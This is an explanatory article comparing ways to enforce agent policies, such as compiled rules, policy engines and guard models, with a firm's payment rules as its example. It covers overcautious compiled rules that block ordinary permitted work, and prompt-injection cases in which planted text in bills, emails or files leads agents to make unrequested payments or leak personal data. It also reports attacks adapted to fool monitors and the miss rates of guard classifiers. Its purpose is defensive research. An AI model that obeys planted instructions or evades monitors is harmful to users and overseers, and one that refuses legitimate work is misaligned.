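The retail policy in τ²-bench tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by looking up the customer's ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication. The agent could therefore never authenticate anybody or use any other tool.

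The third pass catches this without understanding the sentence. Its table lists the two lookup tools as the ones that satisfy the condition, so it removes them from the set of blocked tools. It found five kinds of structural defect:

| Defect | Airline candidates | Retail candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the tool that would satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
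| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| Needs a condition that no tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

Many candidates are duplicates because the model went through each policy five times. After merging duplicates and dropping minority candidates, NOMOS kept 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Yu and colleagues also ran a separate extraction with no checks. In that run, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work properly.

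A stronger model doesn't remove the problem. Yu and colleagues gave the airline policy to a frontier model, and 6 of the 91 candidate rules it wrote referred to an argument that the tool didn't have. Another rule required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could be used. The airline setting has no authentication tool, so that rule would have refused every call.

The deadlock check tests one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that block each other. Suppose one rule stops the firm's agent from looking up a supplier until the user has confirmed the bill, and another stops it from asking for confirmation until it has looked up the supplier. Each rule passes the check, but together they prevent the agent from paying anyone.

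### Rules that work but mean something else

The telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before it sends a payment request. NOMOS compiled this into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule is structurally valid because it names a real tool and a condition that the program can evaluate.

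Yu and colleagues caught it with a replay test. They took recorded runs in which the agent had completed the task without the gate, and counted how many calls each rule would have blocked. This rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition, attached to the tool that resumes a suspended phone line, would have blocked none of 44 calls. They therefore test each pair of rule and tool separately, so that they can remove a harmful pair without losing a useful one.

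The replay test needs no language model and costs little to run for any firm that keeps logs, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works. Yu and colleagues developed it in the telecom setting, and they set the warning threshold at 90% partly because this rule refused only 47 of the 49 calls. The test gave no warnings on the airline and retail rules. It also detects only rules that refuse too much, so a rule that never refuses anything would pass.

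A rule can fail because it refers to an argument that the tool doesn't have. In AgentDojo's office suite, the model attached the condition "recipient unknown" to the email tool. The condition reads an argument called "recipient", but the tool's argument is called "recipients", so the condition was never true and the rule never blocked an email. Five of the six rule-tool pairs in that suite had a mismatched argument, and attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 7.3% without any rules. Yu and colleagues added a check that finds these mismatches and substitutes a broader condition, and attack success there fell to zero.

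Another error involved an airline policy that bars customers from modifying basic-economy flights but lets them change cabin. NOMOS's rule blocks both, because one tool makes both kinds of change. Yu and colleagues missed the error when they compared the compiled rules with a set they had written by hand, because the handwritten set contained the same mistake and matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals. They found it only by having a second language model review the refusals against the full policy and then checking the disputed cases in the transcripts.

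### What the compiled rules achieved

With the gate, the share of database changes that were violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% (3 of 116) for the airline agent and from 30.8% to 6.9% (40 of 582) for the retail agent. If one "yes" covers a whole announced batch of changes, the airline rate with the gate is still 2.6%, and the retail rate is 5.3%. Violations were counted using the handwritten rules, so any that those rules miss are also missing from these figures.

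Most of the 40 remaining retail violations come from gaps in the translation. In 21 of them, the agent broke one of two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into a rule. One of those clauses covers where a refund may go. NOMOS extracted rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy and 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy. While the agent works, nothing warns the operator that a clause has no corresponding rule.

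The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, because the gate blocked 226 attempts. But its single-run success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, and the share of tasks it completed in all five runs rose from 20% to 32%. The gain was statistically clear when a task had to succeed in two, three or four runs in a row, but not in one or five. The retail agent's success rate hardly changed.

Some refusals caused problems that the policy's writers may not have intended. In one conversation, a customer confirmed a booking, but the booking call failed because of a formatting error. The agent corrected the call and tried again, but the gate blocked it because the first attempt had already used the customer's confirmation. The agent then handed the customer over to a human. Yu and colleagues defend this because an agent that retries by itself can depart from what the customer approved. But most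 customers would probably prefer the retry if the booking were identical.

### Rules from a document or from each request

NOMOS compiles a document once and applies the same rules to every task. Progent's JSON rules can also come from a language model, in which case the model writes a new policy for each request. In early 2025, Tsai and Bagdasarian proposed Conseca, which fits an agent's policy to its context, in a paper subtitled "A Policy for Every Purpose". *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) cites that paper as background.

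Shi and colleagues illustrate Progent with an example in which a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes a policy that allows these too. A solver compares the two policies and finds that the new one allows more, so the change needs approval from a person or from a setting the operator has chosen. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.

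One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this leads the model to propose permission to send email, the solver again detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it. Permissions can therefore only shrink unless somebody approves an increase. On AgentDojo, 6% of updates needed approval. Alice's legitimate request and the attacker's both expand the policy, so the solver can't tell them apart and the approver has to. If the first policy is too broad, an attacker may not need to expand it.

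That is what happened with "pay the bill". Yu and colleagues ran Progent's automatic version and NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with gemma-4-26B as the agent and as the author of Progent's policies:

| Banking tasks | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

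Sixteen attacks got past Progent, three of them in the task where the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a named file. The request contains no account number, so a policy that the model derives from it can't specify the right account. The policy has to allow the payment tool, so it also allows a payment to the attacker's account. Nine more attacks succeeded when the user asked the agent to pay a bill "like last month", which doesn't name an account either.

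NOMOS refused every payment to the attacker in these tasks because its rule requires the account number to come from the user or the transaction history, however the user phrases the request. But in the bill-file task, the supplier's real account number also appears only in the file, so NOMOS refused the honest payment too and didn't complete the task. A live user could confirm the account number, but in AgentDojo the agent gets one instruction and can't ask anyone.

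NOMOS's developers ran this comparison themselves and have not released their code. They also wrote the banking policy, because AgentDojo doesn't include one, and revised it once after looking at runs without attacks. With only 16 tasks, the difference in benign utility between the two systems isn't statistically significant. The 0% figure counts an attack as successful only if it achieved the attacker's stated goal. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the planted instruction still led the agent to pay somebody already in the transaction history. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250.

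Part of that gap comes from another requirement that was lost in translation. The written policy forbids any change that the user hasn't asked for. The compiled condition treats a payment as requested if the user has named the recipient or the recipient is in the history. It never checks whether the user asked for the payment itself.

Another group's test suggests that Progent's results depend heavily on the model. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, compared Progent with their own system on half of AgentDojo's cases, drawn from all four settings. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, Progent lowered benign utility from 87.8% to 81.6%, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded. With Qwen3.6-flash, it lowered benign utility from 85.7% to 65.3%.

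A document-based policy can block much more legitimate work than it did in the banking case. In AgentDojo's Slack workspace, NOMOS reduced attack success from 70.5% to 0%, but it also reduced benign utility from 90.5% to 14.3%. Ordinary Slack tasks often involve a link or channel that the agent finds by reading messages, and a rule that accepts only targets the user has named blocks nearly all of these tasks. The firm's payments are closer to the banking case, where the user or the payment history usually supplies the account.

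The two approaches can work together because Progent also accepts rules that apply to every task. The firm could write R1 once as a permanent rule and have the model narrow the agent's permissions further for each request. Yu and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### Tests that come from the same reading

In *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (March 2026), Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy of Apple used a language model to translate access-control sentences into Rego. The model first extracts the parts of each sentence, such as who may do what to which record and under which conditions, and then writes the rule from them. The system generates tests from the same parts. They reported that 95.3% of the policies for accepted sentences compiled. Of those, 82.2% passed a test with a request they should allow, and 98.9% passed one with a request they should refuse.

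The 98.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a policy that refuses everything also passes every test of the second kind. Both kinds of test also repeat any mistakes made in extraction. If a sentence lets "the assigned nurse" read a patient's record and the model drops "assigned", the rule lets every nurse read it, and the tests miss the error because they lack the word too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list separate test generation as future work for this reason.

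Their September 2026 paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, names four errors that compile without complaint:

- The sentence forbids something, but the policy has no rule that forbids it.
- A qualifier such as "for their team" disappears.
- A specific person, such as the assigned nurse, becomes everyone with that role.
- The policy has no default, and some software treats the resulting undefined answer as permission.

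The first error can stay hidden for a long time, because a policy that denies by default refuses the forbidden action anyway, as long as no other rule allows it. If somebody later adds a permission broad enough to cover that action, no rule overrides the permission and the action is allowed.

The new version adds two checks that compare the rule with the original sentence. If the sentence mentions ownership ("their own records") or a status ("pending"), the rule must contain a matching condition. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, met a style checker's rules and passed the system's own tests, whether or not it matched what the sentence's author wanted. On 372 sentences, the full system produced a correct policy for 50.3%, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Most of that difference comes from sentences for which the single prompt produced no policy. On the 77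 sentences that both translated, the full system was correct for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%.

### What a solver can and can't check

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in March that teams can write their policies in plain English and have its service convert them to Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A language model drafts the policy, then AWS validates it with Cedar's analysis tools and checks it against the descriptions of the agent's tools. According to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration*, somebody should review and adopt the drafts within seven days, after which AWS deletes them.

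This analysis can find a policy that contradicts itself or has no effect, but it can't check whether the policy matches what the author meant. Suppose the firm enters R2 and the model leaves out "a day", so the draft limits each payment to 500 euros. The draft is valid Cedar, fits the payment tool and allows some payments while refusing others. Only a reader who remembers the daily limit will notice that it is missing. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* extends the service to rules about cumulative effects and the order of calls, so the service may be able to express the daily total. Somebody still has to check that the draft includes it.

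Mondl and colleagues at the security company Sondera built a similar system in June 2026. One model writes Cedar rules, Cedar's tools check them for errors and contradictions, and a second model judges whether they match the written policy. They tested it on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records. An earlier team had turned 23 of those rules into code by hand. Mondl and colleagues report that their system covered substantially more.

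Mondl and colleagues measured coverage by replaying recorded runs through the rules and counting how many the rules would have blocked. They did not measure whether the agent could still do its work. On ordinary tasks with no attacker, the rules blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. A policy that refused every change would have scored 100%. The two rules that applied most often required the agent to restate which patient it meant before a change and to get confirmation. Agents might have met these requirements after a refusal, but replaying a recording can't test that. Mondl and colleagues themselves warn that developers switch the protection off when rules are too narrow.

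ActGov uses a solver more ambitiously. A language model proposes rules from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and examples of successful attacks. People also write safety assertions, such as "no outgoing message based on untrusted text". The solver then looks for a counterexample:

$$\exists\, r, v:\;\; \text{Dom}(r) \land P(r, v) \land \neg A(r, v)$$

Here $r$ is a set of facts about a proposed action, $\text{Dom}(r)$ means that this combination of facts is possible, $P(r, v)$ means that the policy gives decision $v$ on it, and $A$ is the assertion. If the solver finds such a case, the model revises the rules. If there is none, the policy satisfies the assertion for every possible combination of facts. A person reviews the rules before they take effect. The solver's check is stronger than ToolGuard's tests, but it covers only the assertions somebody thought to write. Like VeriGuard, ActGov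 relies at run time on a language model that an attacker could mislead, in ActGov's case about whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

ActGov's rules were developed on one half of the AgentDojo benchmark and tested on the other. They reduced attack success to 0% with all four models tested, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues then applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which agents have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed on AgentDyn and 76.7% with no rules. A firm that gives its agent new tools or a new kind of work should therefore expect to revise its rules, even if the written policy hasn't changed.

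## What do enforced rules miss, and can a second model cover it?

Even if the firm has translated R1 to R3 correctly and its monitor applies them to every payment and email, the agent can still do harm without breaking them. The monitor doesn't check R4, because no program can compute whether a bill looks wrong. The usual remedy is to have a second language model read the policy and judge each action. It can catch some of what the rules miss, but an attacker may be able to fool it too.

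### Harm that a working monitor lets through

Sometimes the rules allow the harmful action. The NOMOS gate let through planted payments to accounts already in the payment history. In one run that Yu and colleagues describe, the user had only asked a question, and the agent made four payments of $10,000 to payees on file. The firm's R2 would have stopped those payments, but it would have allowed one payment of 400 euros. A rule that requires a matching request for each payment would stop both, but nobody has tested such a rule with NOMOS.

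In another run, the user asked the agent to email an address, and the agent sent that address the user's passport and card numbers. The written policy barred sending such details only if the user had not named the address, so even a perfect translation of the policy would have allowed the email.

Other attacks need no tool call. In AgentDojo's travel setting, one attacker goal is to make the agent recommend a particular place to the user. That goal accounted for four of the five attacks that succeeded against gemma with the gate running. A misled agent can also assure the user that a forged bill is genuine. If the user then confirms the payment, R1 and R2 allow it.

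The monitor can also apply a correct rule to a wrong fact. NOMOS treats a file as named by the user if the file's ID appears in the user's messages. In two runs, the agent deleted files 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders, and the monitor allowed it because the user's request contained a numbered list, whose numbers matched the file IDs. In a third run, the monitor blocked the agent from deleting file 11, which the user wanted deleted, and the agent deleted file 1 instead.

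An action can also take a route that the monitor doesn't cover, and then no rule applies to it.

R4 needs judgement, as many security decisions do. Wang and colleagues give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder in their paper on agent–human interaction. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, and a list of forbidden commands doesn't include that information.

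### How a guard model works

A guard model is a second language model that reads a policy and judges the agent's inputs, outputs or actions. For R4, it could work as follows:

1. The agent proposes to pay 400 euros to a known supplier, and the monitor finds no violation of R1 or R2.
2. The software holds the payment and writes a new prompt for the guard. It contains R4, some examples of suspicious bills, the user's request, the bill, earlier bills from the same supplier and the proposed call.
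3. The guard returns a verdict with a short reason.
4. An ordinary program reads the verdict and either makes the payment or refuses it.

The policy is still text in a prompt, but the model requesting the payment no longer decides whether to follow it. If the guard returns "block", the payment does not go through.

The guard also has an easier job than the agent. It only answers one question, so it has no task that a rule could obstruct. It has no tools, so the worst an attacker can get from it is a wrong verdict. The operator chooses what it reads. The software supplies the full policy with every question, so the guard's input doesn't grow over a long session and compaction can't remove a rule.

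But the guard can still be wrong, and if it reads the bill, it reads whatever the attacker wrote there.

A guard could help with some of the other failures too. If it is given the user's request, it might flag four payments of $10,000 that the request didn't include. It can also check the agent's final answer, which never reaches the payment monitor. But it can't correct a false payment history if it relies on the same history, or check an action that bypasses the checkpoint.

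An early version of the idea, *Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025), did poorly. It used models to extract rules from a company's design documents and turned the rules into prompts for two guards, one for an application's inputs and one for its outputs. On 100 inputs and 100 outputs for each of two applications, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 68 to 73% of the time. A one-billion-parameter model was right 32 to 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Kholkar and Ahuja consider the GPT-4o results good enough for a first line of defence that flags unclear cases for a person. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer guards do much better.

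### Two systems called PolicyGuard

Two unrelated systems from 2026 are called *PolicyGuard*. The one for coding agents (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) is a guard meant to stop developers from pasting passwords, personal data or confidential business information into their prompts. It checks each prompt before the coding agent receives it and returns allow, block or review. It doesn't check the agent's actions, so it wouldn't stop a bad payment or command.

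The policy is a plain text file of 106 lines, with definitions, decision rules and 12 examples. Editing the first draft into the final version took about 15 minutes. On 927 test prompts, the guard stopped 96.5% of those it should have stopped (13 misses) and 3.0% of those it should have let through (17 false alarms). Park and colleagues generated the prompts synthetically and did no dedicated adversarial testing, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the guard would stop somebody who is trying to get past it.

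Results also depend on the guard model. With the same policy file, Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped 86.4% of the prompts it should have stopped, and Llama 3.1 8B stopped 64.1%. A firm that switches to a cheaper guard model has to test the policy again.

Park and colleagues also gave the guard the same policy as JSON. Detection fell from 96.5% to 92.7%, and they report that accuracy fell from 96.8% to 90.7%. They suggest that models learn mostly from prose and may read JSON as data rather than as instructions. That is reasonable, but the advantage of prose is less clear than the accuracy figures suggest, because the JSON version also raised fewer false alarms (1.3% instead of 3.0%). Its detection and false-alarm rates work out to about 27 misses and 7 false alarms, or 34 errors compared with 30 for prose, which would put its accuracy at about 96%. The reported 90.7% doesn't follow from these rates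 unless they counted some verdicts differently. The result also applies only to a policy that a model reads, since a program that looks up a spending limit still needs structured data.

The other system, *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), checks actions. It puts a verifier between a customer-service agent and the tools that change its database. Before deployment, a model turns the written policy into a checklist for each tool. When the agent proposes a change, the verifier reads the conversation, the policy and the checklist, and marks each requirement as met or not. If it blocks the change, it tells the agent what is missing, such as an offer of insurance or the customer's confirmation.

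They tested it on τ²-bench's airline tasks, with the same model as agent and verifier. The score is the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four of its runs:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard (generated code) | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

With only 50 tasks, the gain for a single model could be due to chance, but the three models together show a real improvement. In 24 of the tasks the agent should refuse, and with the verifier every agent did so in all four runs. ToolGuard's code also improved refusals, but it blocked many legitimate changes. Of the 26 tasks that require a change, the agent using Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 in all four runs with neither safeguard, 5 with ToolGuard and 15 with the verifier.

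Kang and colleagues attribute this to the conversation, which ToolGuard's functions don't receive. About two thirds of the airline's requirements concern what the agent and the customer have said or done before a change. When the researchers also removed the conversation from the verifier's input, the verifier blocked every legitimate change in 104 runs.

The reason is general. Suppose the same call, "cancel booking 12", is right after some conversations and wrong after others, and a share $q$ of these conversations call for a refusal. A check that receives only the call has to give the same answer every time, so its error rate on that call is at least

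$$\min(q,\, 1-q).$$

This is a reason to give the check the history, but it doesn't show that the check has to be a language model, since NOMOS and FORGE also use the conversation. A model's advantage is that it can recognise a confirmation or a reason in any wording. According to Kang and colleagues, FORGE's published airline policy looks for these with keyword lists, which fail when a customer phrases something differently.

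The verifier slows conversations down. Yu and colleagues built their own version and compared it with their gate on the airline tasks. An average conversation took 37.1 seconds with the verifier and 21.3 with the gate, and the verifier needed 347 model calls over 250 conversations. Task success was similar. When Yu and colleagues switched to a verifier model that runs locally, the share of tasks completed in all five runs was 16%, compared with 32% for the gate. They have an interest in their own gate doing well, but Park and colleagues' results also depended heavily on the model. Sixteen extra seconds hardly matter to a firm paying bills. The local verifier's weaker results matter more if the firm wants to keep its payment data on its own machines.

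A guard also needs a default for when it fails. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks by users in conversation, includes another reimplementation of the verifier. This version lets a call through if the verifier's answer is malformed or the model provider is down, which is the wrong default for payments. Park and colleagues' design blocks the prompt in such cases. In their tests, however, a fallback program extracted a decision from the roughly 10% of the guard's answers that weren't valid JSON.

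### Logic rules, hand-written code and a model on the same facts

A guard model and a rule engine usually receive different information, so it is hard to tell which one judges better. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) gave three kinds of judge the same facts about an agent's tools. The first was a set of rules in answer set programming, a logic language related to Datalog. The second was ordinary Python code with risk scores and thresholds. The third was gpt-oss-120b with the policy in its prompt.

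In one test, the judges had to allow or block 20 tool calls or short sequences of calls. In one sequence, an agent read records from a database and then updated a project on GitHub, a code-hosting service. Each step was acceptable alone, but together they could send private data to an outside service, which R3 is meant to prevent. All three judges got all 20 cases right.

Ravindran and Deochake then weakened the policies. Without the explicit rules and the list of risky combinations in its prompt, the model got 15 of 20 cases right. It blocked four legitimate cases and allowed one that it should have blocked. The Python code got 16 right without its checks on combinations, and all four errors allowed a forbidden sequence. So neither the model nor the code could infer the missing rules from the facts. Ravindran and Deochake designed the 20 cases together with the rules, so the perfect scores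 mainly show that all three judges implement the same policy.

A second test covered which tools the firm should admit at all, using eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones with harmless-looking descriptions. Given only the descriptions, the model rejected none of the tools, though it warned about five malicious ones. The logic rules rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones. Once the facts included what each tool did in a trial run, all three judges reached 88% accuracy, so better facts made more difference than the choice of judge.

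The model received a short list of facts from the surrounding software instead of the tools' code or text output. This gives an attacker much less opportunity to address the model directly. It also means these results don't show how well the model would judge a bill, where the text itself may be the evidence.

### Claude Code's auto mode

The most widely used guard with published error rates is probably the one in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks actions in place of the user. The ordinary permission rules run first, except for allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. Reading files, or editing files inside the project, needs no further check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic published the report.

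The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a wrong decision. It also removes the tool results, because attackers plant instructions there. If a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the command that would send them. When Anthropic put the explanations and results back, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

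It works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, biased towards blocking. The second reasons about the flagged actions and allows those it classifies as safe.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

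The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The sample has only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" a set of code changes, for example, doesn't clearly allow the agent to overwrite their history. The same problem would arise if a user told the payments agent to "sort out the Miller bill", which may or may not be permission to pay it. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's prompt to fix this, but every change did more harm than good.

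besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary of a stress test, reports a much worse result. In 128 constructed scenarios, auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%. This is partly because some actions, such as edits inside the project, never reach the classifier. Among the kinds of action that do reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. These figures need checking against the original study, and any miss rate depends on which cases the tester picks.

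Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study where paid human testers caught 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier over two weeks. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts, such as whether the code would be made public, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This fits the ToolGuardian result that better facts improve judgement.

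The 0.00% attack success rate in Anthropic's commissioned injection test is weaker evidence about the classifier than it looks. The attackers had optimised their texts against an older Claude model, not the classifier. Even with all permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the classifier had very few attacks to stop that would otherwise have succeeded.

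### Attacks on the guard itself

Two papers report attacks on the guard and the agent together. *AgentWatcher* (2026) presents a monitor for prompt injection, tests it against attackers who add text meant for the monitor, and acknowledges that such text can influence the monitor's decision. *Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026) reports that in eight combinations of monitoring method and model, fixed attacks succeeded at most 14% of the time, while attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded in 37 to 99% of cases within five attempts. The models were small and old, so the rates may not apply to a guard built on a current frontier model. But Nasr and colleagues (2025) found the same gap between fixed and adapted attacks on detectors.

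These results matter for how we combine error rates. The chance that a planted instruction gets past both models is

$$P(\text{agent fooled}) \times P(\text{guard fooled} \mid \text{agent fooled}).$$

Suppose 2% of hostile bills fool the agent and the guard misses 10% of attacks on average. If the two errors were independent, 0.2% of hostile bills would get through. But if the texts that fool the agent also tend to fool the guard, so that it misses 60% of them, 1.2% would get through. An attacker who searches for texts that fool both raises the rate further. Using the same model for the agent and the guard, as Kang and colleagues did to keep their comparison fair, probably makes shared weaknesses more likely.

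### The circularity objection

Wang and colleagues argue that using one language model to guard another is circular. If planted text can take over the agent, similar text may take over the guard, which would then need its own guard. They accept that a guard may work for narrow, structured inputs, but say the important security decisions usually involve open-ended text. They also cite evidence that even models trained as judges become much less accurate on material unlike their training data.

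They also wrote in April 2026 that none of the 21 agent products they surveyed relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. Claude Code's auto mode has since weakened that point, though it doesn't rely on the model alone either. Permission rules still apply, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

The case for guards is that some rules can't be written as code. Nobody has written R4 as code, so without a guard the firm would have to use a rough substitute, such as a limit on price increases, or have a person read every bill. Kang and colleagues also show that a model can apply a policy about conversations with fewer wrongful refusals than code that doesn't read the conversations.

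How much the objection matters depends on what the guard reads and what its verdict can do. Anthropic's classifier avoids the most direct form of the attack because it never receives the bill or web page containing the planted text. Some of the attacker's text can still reach it through the agent's tool calls, for example in the reference line of a payment.

R4 can't have this protection, because the guard has to read the bill to judge whether it looks wrong, and the attacker may have written the bill. The software could pass on only the supplier, the amount and the date, but then the forged 400-euro bill from a supplier who usually charges 390 would look normal. The signs of forgery may be in the wording or the layout, which the guard wouldn't see.

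The firm can still limit what a fooled guard costs. If $r$ is the verdict of the enforced rules and $g$ the guard's, the payment software can require

$$\text{allow} = r \land g.$$

The guard can then refuse a payment that R1 and R2 permit, but it can't approve one that they forbid. If a malicious bill gets past the guard, the attacker gains no more than the rules alone would have allowed. A guard that replaces the user's approval is riskier, because its mistakes let through actions that would otherwise wait for a person. In the payments example, the guard's approval of a bill should never count as the confirmation that R2 requires.

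## Which form should carry which rule?

The firm now has to choose a form for each of its four rules. The choice depends mainly on what information a check would need and how serious a mistake would be. The table compares the four forms and the guard model.

| | Prompt policy | Structured data | Program code | Rule language | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evaluates the rule | the agent's own model | a fixed checking program | a function that runs before the call | a policy engine | a second language model |
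| What attacker text can change | the decision itself | the proposed call, but not the rule's answer to it | the proposed call, and any fact the function takes from untrusted text | the proposed call, and any fact the engine takes from untrusted text | the verdict, if the text reaches the guard |
| What it can express | anything people can put into words | lists and limits for single calls | anything a program can compute | conditions on recorded facts, in some languages also history, influence and time | judgements such as "looks wrong" |
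| Who can write it | anyone | a careful administrator | a programmer | somebody trained in the language | anyone, but somebody has to test it |
| Testing and proof | repeated runs and attacks, no proof | test cases, and a solver for simple rules | test cases, and proofs for individual functions | test cases, and in some languages analysis of every possible request | labelled cases and attacks, again after each change of model |
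| Run-time cost | a longer input for the model | milliseconds | usually milliseconds, plus database lookups | microseconds to milliseconds, plus collecting the facts | at least one model call, often seconds |
| Typical failure | the model ignores or loses the rule | three payments of 400 euros | a bug or an outdated record | a mistranslated rule or a missing fact | a missed attack or a wrongful refusal |

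Enforced rules are easier to test because the same call and the same facts should always give the same answer. Ravindran and Deochake recommend mutation tests for their logic rules, in which somebody deliberately puts an error in a rule to see whether any test fails. If the firm raises the daily limit from 500 to 5,000 euros and all its tests still pass, the tests don't cover R2. They also recommend independently written test cases, though passing all of these tests doesn't prove that a policy is complete.

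### Who can write an enforceable rule?

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues at UCLA published their survey of 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins. They found that 14 products let somebody write a policy, 15 ask for approval while the agent works, and 16 let somebody set boundaries such as permitted folders. (Their detailed table lists 14 policy mechanisms from 11 products, so the first figure may count some products more than once.)

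End users mostly write prose, for example in the instruction files of Claude Code and of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent's own model then has to enforce those rules on itself. In the survey, 5 of the 14 policy mechanisms in products work this way. Developers write configuration files and code, which ordinary programs enforce. Rules that an operating system or cloud platform enforces are the most reliable, but they usually need an administrator. None of the 13 papers on policy specification relies on end users to write the policy in free prose.

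The people with the least technical skill therefore get the weakest enforcement, and Wang and colleagues found no easy way for them to get stronger enforcement. At the firm, the bookkeeper who knows what a suspicious bill looks like probably can't write a Datalog rule. A language model could translate the bookkeeper's prose into a rule, but with the errors that NOMOS and similar systems make. For R1 and R2, it is safer for a programmer to write the check once and for the bookkeeper to maintain the figures it reads, such as the daily limit.

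### Three questions for each rule

*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) sorts policies by whether the rule is strict or fuzzy and whether the enforcement is deterministic or depends on a model. A ban on flattering the user is fuzzy, so a model has to enforce it. A ban on deleting a database is strict, and Baracaldo calls the mistake of leaving it to the prompt "Pretty Please" enforcement. The paper recommends deterministic enforcement wherever the rule is precise enough.

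The firm can turn this into three questions:

1. Does the rule concern an action at the tool boundary? A check on tool calls can stop a payment, but not a misleading answer. Rules about what the agent tells people belong in the prompt, with a guard on the final answer if a wrong one could do harm.
2. What does the check need to know? If the arguments are enough, a permission file will do. A running total or an earlier approval calls for a function or a policy engine, with records that the agent can't edit. If the rule depends on where data came from, the software also has to track provenance. If it needs judgement, the firm needs a guard model or a person.
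3. Can the firm undo the action? If it can, the software may let doubtful cases through and log them. If it can't, the software should refuse or ask.

The answer to the second question makes a measurable difference. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares lists of permitted tools with policies that also constrain the order of calls, their arguments and their relation to earlier results. A language model wrote both kinds of policy from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to refund "the person who sent me money last week", a tool list has to permit the payment tool with any account and any amount. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the transactions first, then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount in last week's records.

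The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and they checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, tool lists ruled out 83 to 87% of 949 attacks, depending on the model, and Sapien's policies ruled out 93 to 95%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, tool lists ruled out only 32% of 212 attacks and Sapien's policies 65%. The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and designed them to misuse tools that the user's task needs, which a tool list can't prevent. With the stateful policies, agents completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy.

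The firm's rules come out as follows:

| Rule | What the check needs to know | Can the firm undo the action? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, known accounts | the recipient, the accounts the user typed, past payments | no | a rule in a language such as Cedar; an unknown account waits for the user |
| R2, daily limit | the amount, the day's total, any confirmation | no | a function with a protected ledger, the limit in a data file, and a question to the user above it |
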